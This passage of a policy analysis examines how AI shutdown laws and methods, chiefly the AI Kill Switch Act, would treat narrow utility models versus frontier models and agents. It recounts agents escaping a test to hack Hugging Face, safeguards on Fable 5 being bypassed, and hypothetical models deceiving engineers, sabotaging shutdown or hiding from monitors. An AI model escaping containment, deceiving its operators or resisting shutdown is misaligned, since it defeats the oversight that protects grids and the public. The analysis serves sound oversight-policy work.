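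At any plausible prices, the pump monitor and the demand forecaster are far below the threshold. A narrow model that took $10,000 of computing power to develop would be at one ten-thousandth of it. Only cost keeps narrow models out, because the definition has no generality test like those in the EU and Californian laws. A single-purpose model for driving trucks would qualify if its development used enough computing power. The sponsors may intend this, since Lieu's office spoke of AI that takes actions, such as "controlling transportation systems", when the bill was announced.

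The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" is much broader than its cost threshold. It includes anything that meets the general definition of AI in federal law, and any "system, software, hardware, tool, or other utility" that operates autonomously by using such AI. The second part covers agents and machines built around a model, such as a robot that takes instructions from one.

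The bill doesn't specify how the cost threshold applies to these combined systems. The agent software in case D might have cost $200,000 to write, but it calls a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The outage software is a covered technology if the computing power used to train the model counts towards the development of the whole system, but not if only the computing power used to build the software counts. Coverage also depends on whether D "operates autonomously" when an engineer approves or rejects every recommendation.

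### Would the bill cover a utility?

The bill's duties fall on a "covered entity", which must meet three requirements. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must make the technology available to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. And, together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

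The grid operator in case D probably meets the first requirement, since its outage software incorporates a covered model in the ordinary sense of the word. It fails the second because only its own staff use the software. If it also ran a customer-service chatbot on the same model, it would come closer to meeting the second, since the public would use the model through the operator's website. It would still fail the third requirement because, although a large utility may take in many billions of dollars a year, it earns them by selling or delivering electricity.

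The utility is therefore not a covered entity, and neither is a vendor of grid software unless its sales of model-based products are very large. A partner at the law firm Reed Smith reads the bill the same way in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, saying that the revenue threshold should ease concern that the bill "will reach the everyday deployer".

That only means the utility has no duties under the bill. If the Secretary orders the model's provider to stop inference, the utility's outage software stops working at the same time as everyone else's. The provider must then notify its operators and users of the order and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". Because this notice comes after the order, the utility might first learn of the order when its software fails.

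The bill gives the utility no way to object either, so a grid operator that lost a tool it relied on would have to persuade the provider to make its case. The provider, as the covered entity, can petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails. The provider can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

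Case C falls outside the bill for another reason. A developer that publishes a model for download is not offering it through an API or a hosted service. According to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu confirmed in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he did not rule out including them later in an alert system. The language model in the utility's control room would keep running, as would any copy that someone had turned into an agent.

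### Infrastructure in the rules and in an emergency

The bill separates the abilities that a company must maintain from the orders that the Secretary can give. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary must write rules requiring covered entities to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- terminate users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down

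When writing these rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme with milder steps. A company might slow the model, disable one of its abilities, or move an operation that depends on it "to a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

The clause on emergency orders mentions neither backups nor infrastructure. Once the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the company must take whatever action the order specifies. The action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which measures it against the danger. If the incident was grave enough, a full shutdown could satisfy this wording even if it left a dozen control rooms unable to monitor their systems.

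The bill allows the Secretary to take the control rooms into account. The order "may include" any of the four actions above, so it could specify a less disruptive one, and rules written with infrastructure in mind might have left the company able to carry it out. The third action would be especially useful because, if investigators traced a rogue agent to a few accounts, the provider could suspend those and leave the grid operator's account alone. But the bill leaves this choice to an official working in a hurry.

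Switching to an earlier version would help only if that version were safe. In July, OpenAI had to stop a whole family of research models. In a case like that, a utility that switched to last year's model from the same family might still be running a dangerous model. A different kind of backup, such as a fixed rule or a person with a checklist, avoids that problem.

The bill also refers to critical infrastructure when it defines the covered incidents that can trigger an order. A covered incident can be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a covered technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. One listed example is behaviour contrary to instructions in a context relating to critical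 infrastructure. A frontier model that acted contrary to instructions while running in a grid could therefore give the Secretary grounds for an order before anyone was harmed. The failure of a pump monitor would not be grounds for an order, even if it killed ten people, because only a covered technology can cause a covered incident.

### Gaps at the frontier end

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. An incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the entity offers the technology to third parties. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

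Both points can be disputed. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment once they were on the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling, also played a small part in the attack. But a company's lawyers could argue that the episode was still "other structured testing", and that an unreleased model had no customers and no revenue. The bill's wording clearly excludes cases A and B but leaves it unclear whether a real example of case E is covered. If Congress amends the text, the more urgent change is to cover models that companies use only internally.

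The thresholds may change. By the same 90-day deadline, the Secretary must issue a rule updating the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology", and must revise them every year after that. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the technology's capabilities, how developers release model weights, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. None of these factors protects narrow models. As training becomes more efficient, a future Secretary could lower the cost threshold to cover cheaper frontier models, and the lower threshold could also cover some large single-purpose models. A generality requirement like California's would exclude those single-purpose models.

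### "Artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence"

Without its thresholds, the bill would apply to almost everything in the five cases. It borrows the federal definition of artificial intelligence at 15 U.S.C. 9401, the same broad definition used in the CISA guidance. That definition covers the pump monitor and the demand forecaster. Congress wrote it in 2020 for a law on coordinating research, where breadth does no harm, but a shutdown order that applied to "artificial intelligence" without further limits would stop both systems.

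An executive order of 29 September 2026 added to the confusion by telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In *What's In A Name?*, published in November, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order did not change the legal definition. Under this usage, a pump monitor is officially Super Intelligence. If an American agency announced a halt to "dangerous Super Intelligence", it would have to define the phrase in the same document, or plant managers could not tell whether the halt applied to them.

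A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar uses nearly the same word for something far narrower. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No one could easily modify a demand forecaster to do either. The wording on modification would matter more for case C, whose general model is easier to turn into an agent.

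The Sanders–Casar bill would ban such systems and have a new federal agency supervise their destruction. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until that agency had rules in place, though the summary gives no threshold for "advanced". The pause wouldn't switch off a model that a utility was already using, but the ban on deployment could if the agency decided the model met the definition.

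### The other proposals

Three further proposals in Congress focus on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version of her bill already required frontier developers to publish risk assessments and report critical incidents (*Frontier Act Section by Section*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

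The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, comes closest to an emergency shutdown law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's "targeted emergency authority" to stop frontier models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary of Commerce could issue halting orders almost immediately after enactment, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

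Blocking a model's release disrupts infrastructure far less than halting a model already in use. A utility can't depend on a model that nobody has released, so the approval scheme in the MONITOR Act would rarely interrupt anything. An emergency order under the SAFE AI Act could interrupt case D, as could an order under Lieu's bill. None of these proposals targets the small models in cases A and B.

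California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, its training and every derivative under their control. When carrying out a shutdown, they would also have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Perez found that only SB 1047 and Lieu's bill take into account the harm that stopping a system could cause. SB 1047 required developers to consider that harm at the time of the shutdown, when Lieu's bill requires only that the shutdown be proportionate to the incident. However, SB 1047 gave this duty to the developer, which may not know what its customers use the model for.

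In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This is the best-known official argument for looking beyond frontier models. It has some force as a case for regulating AI in sensitive places, and the EU's list of high-risk uses follows the same reasoning. It is weaker as an argument about emergency shutdowns, because a plant's operator can usually disconnect a specialised model on site.

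Chen (2026) reports in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* that Newsom's September 2026 order focused again on frontier models and left the details to an expert panel. If California uses SB 53's definition for the emergency shutoff it is considering, the shutoff will not cover cases A and B. Whether it covers case C would depend on how much computing power was used to train the open-weight model.

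The UK government rejected a kill switch and has not specified which AI systems a shutdown would cover. As of July, the UK had no binding AI statute, according to Perez. To stop a frontier model, ministers would have to turn to general emergency or security powers, which are not limited by any definition of a frontier model.

The table gives each instrument's position in December 2026. "Narrow models" means models like those in cases A and B.

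| Instrument | Status | Test used | Are narrow models inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Generality, with systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force; Annex III duties start 2 December 2027 | Use, such as a safety component in water or electricity supply | Yes, if they serve a safety function |
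| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Imminent harm to life or body | Only if they cause the danger |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | Serious incident | Only if they are involved in the incident |
| California SB 53 | In force; no power to order a stop | Foundation model trained with over 10^26 operations | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; no power to order a stop | Close to California's | No |
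| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In House committee | Over $100 million of computing power; $500 million in revenue | No, unless they are very expensive or the Secretary changes the thresholds |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models that pose a serious and immediate danger | No, as the sponsors describe it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Advanced models, before release | No, as Hashim and colleagues describe it |
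| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; revision outlined in November | Frontier models and their developers | No, as its sponsor describes it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, or ability to disempower humanity | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | No |

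## Can training compute, capability tests or function separate the two kinds?

The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out the pump monitor and the demand forecaster because they are cheap to train, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave them out because each does only one thing. In an emergency, officials may also have to sort systems that nobody has classified. They could use the computing power used to train a system, its performance in tests, or its function, meaning what it is connected to and what it is allowed to do.

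### Estimating training compute

A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (mostly the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of data points the model processes during training. For a language model, these data points are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter that training performs for each data point. Two of these process the data point, as the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Running a trained model requires only the first two, or about 2 × N operations per output. If training goes through the same data several times, D counts every pass. Many recent language models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only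 the parameters used.

The pump monitor in case A might have 10,000 parameters. One pressure reading per second for three years gives about 10^8 data points, so training the monitor on each point once would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP. The demand forecaster in case B might have a million parameters and a billion data points, roughly what 38,000 electricity meters record in three years of hourly readings. Training it would take about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measures hardware in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. On their optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, so it could train the forecaster in six seconds with one pass over the data, or in ten minutes with a hundred passes.

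Training an open-weight language model takes many orders of magnitude more compute. The formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and about 6 × 10^24 for one with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data. The formula agrees well with published figures. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it gives 3.6 × 10^25, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The same paper lists the reported figure for DeepSeek-V3 and outside estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

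Two types of model fall between the forecaster and the chatbots. The first, a time-series foundation model, learns from records in many fields, such as electricity use, road traffic and shop sales, and can then forecast a series it has never seen. Training one with 200 million parameters on 100 billion data points would take about 10^20 FLOP.

The formula is harder to use for a global weather model, because the model applies the same parameters at many points on the globe for each forecast. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time is easier. If a weather agency trained a model on 32 H100s for four weeks, the total would be about 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

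The table puts these models on one scale, with the thresholds in bold. The figures for cases A and B, the time-series model, the weather model and the two unnamed language models are worked examples.

| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pump monitor (case A) | 6 × 10^12 |
| Demand forecaster (case B) | 6 × 10^15 |
| Time-series foundation model | 1 × 10^20 |
| **MIRI draft: monitoring starts** | **10^22** |
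| Weather model | 8 × 10^22 |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10^23 |
| **MIRI draft: training banned** | **10^24** |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10^24 |
| **EU presumption of systemic risk** | **10^25** |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| **California's frontier threshold** | **10^26** |

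GPT-5 took about ten billion times as much computing power to train as the demand forecaster, so even a very bad estimate would be enough to tell them apart. Systems in the middle of the scale are closer together, and the weather model's training compute is within a factor of ten of a small chatbot's. GPT-5 was one of the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it in 2025, but it falls below California's threshold if the estimate of its training compute is right.

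### What MIRI's draft treaty would stop

MIRI's thresholds are the lowest in the table. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

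The limits on hardware reinforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model, but training one of the banned size would be impractical.

Other proposals would ban much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Only four say how much compute would trigger a ban on training, and their thresholds start at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. A ban starting at 10^27 would allow developers to train every model in the table. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. They would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training.

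These are limits on making new models, and the draft treaty would let people keep using existing ones. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft would ban training these models further with more than 10^23 FLOP, but not using them. The weights of many are public, so a ban on use would be unenforceable. A shutdown order that applied the 10^24 threshold to running models would be far stricter than the treaty. It would switch off the alarm summaries in case C only if the utility had chosen the 70-billion-parameter model rather than the smaller one.

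Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that MIRI's plan permits inference on existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. Officials who order an emergency shutdown will have decided that at least one model is. In that case, Barnett suggests monitoring inference, either by looking for prohibited work or by checking that chips run only approved models. An approved list could easily include a demand forecaster.

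However, Barnett expects this kind of containment to be prohibitively difficult, because a model needs much less hardware to run than to train. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. The draft treaty's figure for the combined memory of 16 H100s is 1,280 gigabytes, so one of these models could fit on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Officials can't use a limit on cluster size to find where a finished model is running, although the limit can slow training.

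The hardware limit would also affect some narrow models indirectly. Case B runs in a commercial data centre, which probably has far more than 16 H100s. Under the draft treaty, the operator would have to power off AI hardware there if inspectors could not verify how it was being used. But a model with a million parameters needs only about two million operations to produce an output, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second, so the vendor could run the forecaster on a machine with no AI chips.

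### Dangerous models below a threshold

Regulators adopted training compute as a measure because it used to track ability fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computing power used to train a model and the model's prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. The relationship was simplest when nearly all the computing power went into pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written by the research organisation Epoch AI with members of Google DeepMind.

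Since then, developers have found ways to improve a model that take less computing power. One is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI made from GPT-4o by adding this training and having the model generate more reasoning before it answers. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. The added training probably took less than 10% as much computing power as GPT-4o's pre-training. OpenAI has not published these details, so both the link between the two models and the percentage of computing power are informed guesses.

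Distillation can reduce training compute even more. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and most rules count only the compute used to train the student. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If someone distilled the agent in case E, the copy might keep much of the agent's hacking skill and fall below every threshold in current law.

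Users can also make up for less training by running a model for longer. The model can try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or write out a longer chain of reasoning. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The EU, US and UK threshold regimes that Ansari reviewed place no obligation on inference, the computation used to run a trained model. This gap is a particular problem for a shutdown because a rogue agent that has taken over extra servers can use them for more inference.

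Better algorithms let everyone train a model of a given ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 a little over four years from now. At the fast end, that drop would take just over one year.

A developer could also avoid the rules by training across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates this and finds that about $31 million of hardware would be enough to pass 10^25 FLOP, using clusters too small for any proposed registration requirement, so officials would have no record of the model.

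Some harmful models are tiny. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners recognised synthetic speech only about 60% of the time. The samples came from small voice generators, including one with fewer than 10 million parameters, which is closer in size to the demand forecaster than to a chatbot. As with biological design tools, however, the harm comes from people misusing the models, so the experiment doesn't show that a rogue agent could be equally small.

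Supporters of compute thresholds have a reasonable answer to much of this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that regulators could count the computing power used for reinforcement learning or even inference. They could also use a threshold to decide which models to test, without treating every model above it as dangerous. Epoch AI also sees compute as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Developers know roughly how much compute training will use before it begins, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it can be compared across companies.

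For a shutdown, the main weakness of these repairs is that they depend on the developer's training records, which investigators will not find with an agent on a hijacked server. If they obtained its weights, they could count the parameters, but they would have to guess how much data it was trained on and whether that data included a larger model's outputs.

Small narrow models are much easier to rule out as targets. Reasoning training only works well on a strong pre-trained model, so it would not turn a million-parameter forecaster into an agent. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, though they warn that better algorithms could change this. An official could set a limit well below that, perhaps at 10^20 FLOP, and leave models under it running unless there was a specific reason for suspicion. Compute is more reliable for ruling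 out models than for finding dangerous ones, because the pump monitor and the forecaster would fall under the limit even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Harmless models above a threshold

The opposite error is to restrict a narrow system such as the weather model, which turns measurements of the atmosphere into maps of temperature, wind and rain. It cannot write code or use a password. Under MIRI's draft, the agency would still need approval to train it, and its 32 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. If the agency used about 390 H100s for a month, the training would pass 10^24 FLOP and be illegal without an exemption.

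Scher and colleagues foresaw this. Their draft lets a technical body exempt particular activities, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and says that research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged". They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and shouldn't cover spellcheckers or image recognition. Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes exemptions harder to get by requiring two-thirds of an international council to approve them.

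Exemptions like these suit a treaty that governments negotiate over months. If an emergency order switched off every model above 10^22 FLOP, the weather agency would lose its model at once unless officials had already listed it as exempt. The demand forecaster in case B would keep running, but it might lose the weather data it needs.

Requiring generality as well as computing power, as California's law does, would spare the weather model. The official would then have to decide how general a model must be. The variety of things a model can do matters more here than the number of subjects it covers. The time-series foundation model works on subjects as different as traffic and shop sales, but it always takes in a series of numbers and returns more numbers. It can't follow an instruction or choose a different way to reach a goal, so for the purposes of a shutdown it belongs with the narrow models.

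### What capability tests can show

A capability test measures ability directly. Evaluators put a model in a closed environment, give it tools and a task, and record how often it succeeds. In a hacking test, the model might have to find a flaw in a program and use it to break in. In a test of autonomy, it might have to obtain computing power, copy its weights to a new server or keep working when someone tries to shut it down. Barnett notes that a model capable of such autonomy could spread widely and still be unable to cause large-scale harm, so evaluators have to test for both autonomy and the ability to cause that harm.

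A model that passes a capability test has shown the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the evaluators may have given the model too little time or the wrong tools. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without. A utility's language model might therefore fail a hacking test on its own and pass it after someone added a web browser and a program for running code.

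Tests also cover only the dangers that evaluators have thought of. For this reason Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, but would use them to adjust a compute threshold as algorithms improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general tests. Evaluators at METR have reported that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

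Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be of little use for separating frontier models from narrow ones. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and wants developers to use it in shared safety standards. A single score that every developer published would make comparison quicker, but a demand forecaster doesn't predict text, so it would have no comparable score. Neither would a dangerous system that worked with something other than language.

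The time that testing takes is a more serious problem in an emergency. To test an unknown system, evaluators must first get access from its provider or recover the weights from a machine it is using. They must then build a suitable environment and give the model enough time. The July hack took several days, so a test that stopped after an afternoon might have missed what the agents could do. Testing could also be dangerous, since those agents escaped from an evaluation of their hacking ability.

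Officials would therefore have to rely mainly on test results from before the emergency. These will often exist for a commercial frontier model, because leading developers test their models before release. They are less dependable for an open-weight model, which anyone can modify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, a further round of training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used for pre-training. The copy on a utility's server might therefore differ considerably from the one evaluators tested.

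Narrow models rarely need such a test. An engineer can inspect the demand forecaster and see that it takes a table of weather and consumption figures and returns 24 numbers, one for each hour of the next day. Nobody can ask it to break into a server. The engineer could clear the pump monitor, the time-series model and the weather model the same way, in much less time than a hacking evaluation would take.

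### Sorting by function

Epoch AI points out that compute thresholds are based on a model's structure and neglect its function, which Epoch defines as what the whole system can do with its tools. Someone sorting systems by function would ask whether a system can run code, reach the internet, use passwords, send commands to equipment or change its own software, and whether a person approves its actions. The answers can differ between two installations of the same model.

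The main advantage of sorting by function is that it is the only one of these methods that distinguishes the agents in case D from the agent in case E. The agents in both cases might use the same frontier model, with the same training compute and test scores, but only the agent in case E acts without an engineer's approval.

The questions asked about a system's function have to suit the danger. The EU's list of high-risk uses also sorts AI by function, but it is meant to identify systems whose failure would hurt people. An official trying to contain a rogue agent needs to know which systems could help it act or spread.

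Function is a less reliable guide when the model is very capable. Before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July, a classification based on official permissions would have listed them as systems with no internet access. A demand forecaster in the same environment would have stayed there, because it could not have looked for the flaw the agents used or exploited it. Confining a frontier model depends on the security of everything around it, whereas a narrow model is confined largely by its own lack of ability.

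Human approval has a similar weakness. If the model in case D were working against its operators, it could draft an outage plan that looked sound but would overload a line, and the engineer might not notice. The model in case C could leave an important alarm out of its summary. In both cases the model would need to deceive a person to do damage, so these systems are much safer than case E but less safe than the pump monitor.

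A system's function can also change quickly. A utility could give the model in case C access to its maintenance software in an afternoon, and an inspection from the day before would then be out of date.

Inspectors also have to find out what each system does, mostly from the organisation running it. Ansari warns that the organisation could lie about which model it is using. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference, and found none of them adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to cheat. An electricity company has much less reason to lie and far less ability to hide the truth, but it may not know which model its software vendor uses. Checking every installation would also take much longer than looking up a model's training compute, because thousands of organisations may use the same model in different ways.

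### Applying the tests to the five cases

| Case | Training compute | Capability | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pump monitor | About 10^13 FLOP | Flags unusual readings | Alerts an operator; no internet |
| B: demand forecaster | About 10^16 FLOP | Forecasts demand | Sends figures to a grid operator |
| C: open-weight alarm summaries | About 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for the sizes above | Varies with the model, its fine-tuning and its tools | Advises staff; cannot send commands |
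| D: outage review with a hosted model | That of the frontier model it calls | That of the frontier model, within the tools provided | Drafts plans; an engineer decides |
| E: autonomous agent | Usually near or above the highest thresholds | Can plan and write code; may be able to hack | Runs its own code and holds credentials |

Function separates the five cases best, because it distinguishes D from E and reflects how little C is allowed to do. Training compute is quicker for A and B, which are so far below any proposed threshold that an official could clear both models without visiting either site. The server that runs B might still need an inspection.

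Case C remains unclear whichever test the official uses. Whether it exceeds a compute threshold depends on which model the utility downloaded and where the threshold is. Its capability test results depend on the tools the evaluators supplied. Its current function is harmless, but the utility could change it in an afternoon.

Case D is difficult because it resembles E in compute and capability but is closer to B in function. Whether to stop D as well depends on why the authorities want to stop E. If someone stole an account and gave the agent a criminal task, the model may be working normally, and the grid operator could keep using it. If investigators think the model has learned to deceive its operators, the engineer's approval may not be enough protection, because the outage software relies on the same model.

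## Can the available shutdown methods spare narrow systems?

The shutdown method determines which AI systems go off, and these may include systems the order was not meant to stop. If officials close a data centre to stop only the agent in case E, they may also switch off the demand forecaster in case B, however carefully the order defined its target.

In an explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which someone could intervene in an AI system, from the chips and buildings that run it to the software and networks it acts through. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation able to act there, which may not be the company that developed the AI. Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. A network company, for example, could block one internet address or cut the links between many.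 Whoever issues the order must find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive method that will stop it, and reach the organisation that controls that method. Someone must then check that the method worked.

### Suspending one account or agent

The most precise method is to suspend the account through which an agent uses a hosted model. The provider refuses requests from that account and continues to serve its other customers. For cases where a malicious person is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest restricting API access, filtering internet addresses or blocking the agent's scaffolding. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to suspend a single account.

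If the agent in case E ran under a customer's account, suspending that account would not affect A, B or C. D would also keep running, even if its outage software called the same frontier model. If the developer ran the agent internally, the equivalent would be to pause that one run, as OpenAI's staff must now do after an alert they can't dismiss as false.

Suspending an account takes minutes at most, but finding the right one can take much longer. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own evaluation. An agent may also use more than one account, so suspending the first that investigators find might not be enough. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, complained that agents are running in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them" (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). The bill, introduced in the House in September,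 would have the US standards agency develop standards for controlling AI agents.

### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

If the provider can't isolate the dangerous account, or the model itself is the problem, the next step is to withdraw the model from everyone. A government has forced a company to do this once, through the US order of June 2026, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as the first such intervention.

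Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

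At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The department used an "is informed" letter, an export-control tool that takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies did not review the order first, and that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress no such review was necessary.

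Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply with the letter immediately only by disabling both models for everyone. It did so within hours, cutting off Americans even though the letter did not require this. Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

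Anthropic's other models all stayed available. Anthropic apologised to its customers and objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). One customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Allied countries lost tools they were using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

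A commentator quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* warned of possible far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks in Britain and the rest of Europe, but did not report an actual failure. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that utilities had used for a year would be a harder test.

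On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard. Users of Anthropic's own platforms regained Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, and customers of the big cloud companies regained it soon after.

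### How selective was the withdrawal?

The order separated two models from the rest of Anthropic's products without anyone having to define a frontier model. A similar order would leave the systems in cases A, B and C running. The outage software in case D would have stopped that Friday evening if it relied on Fable 5, but kept running if it used Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

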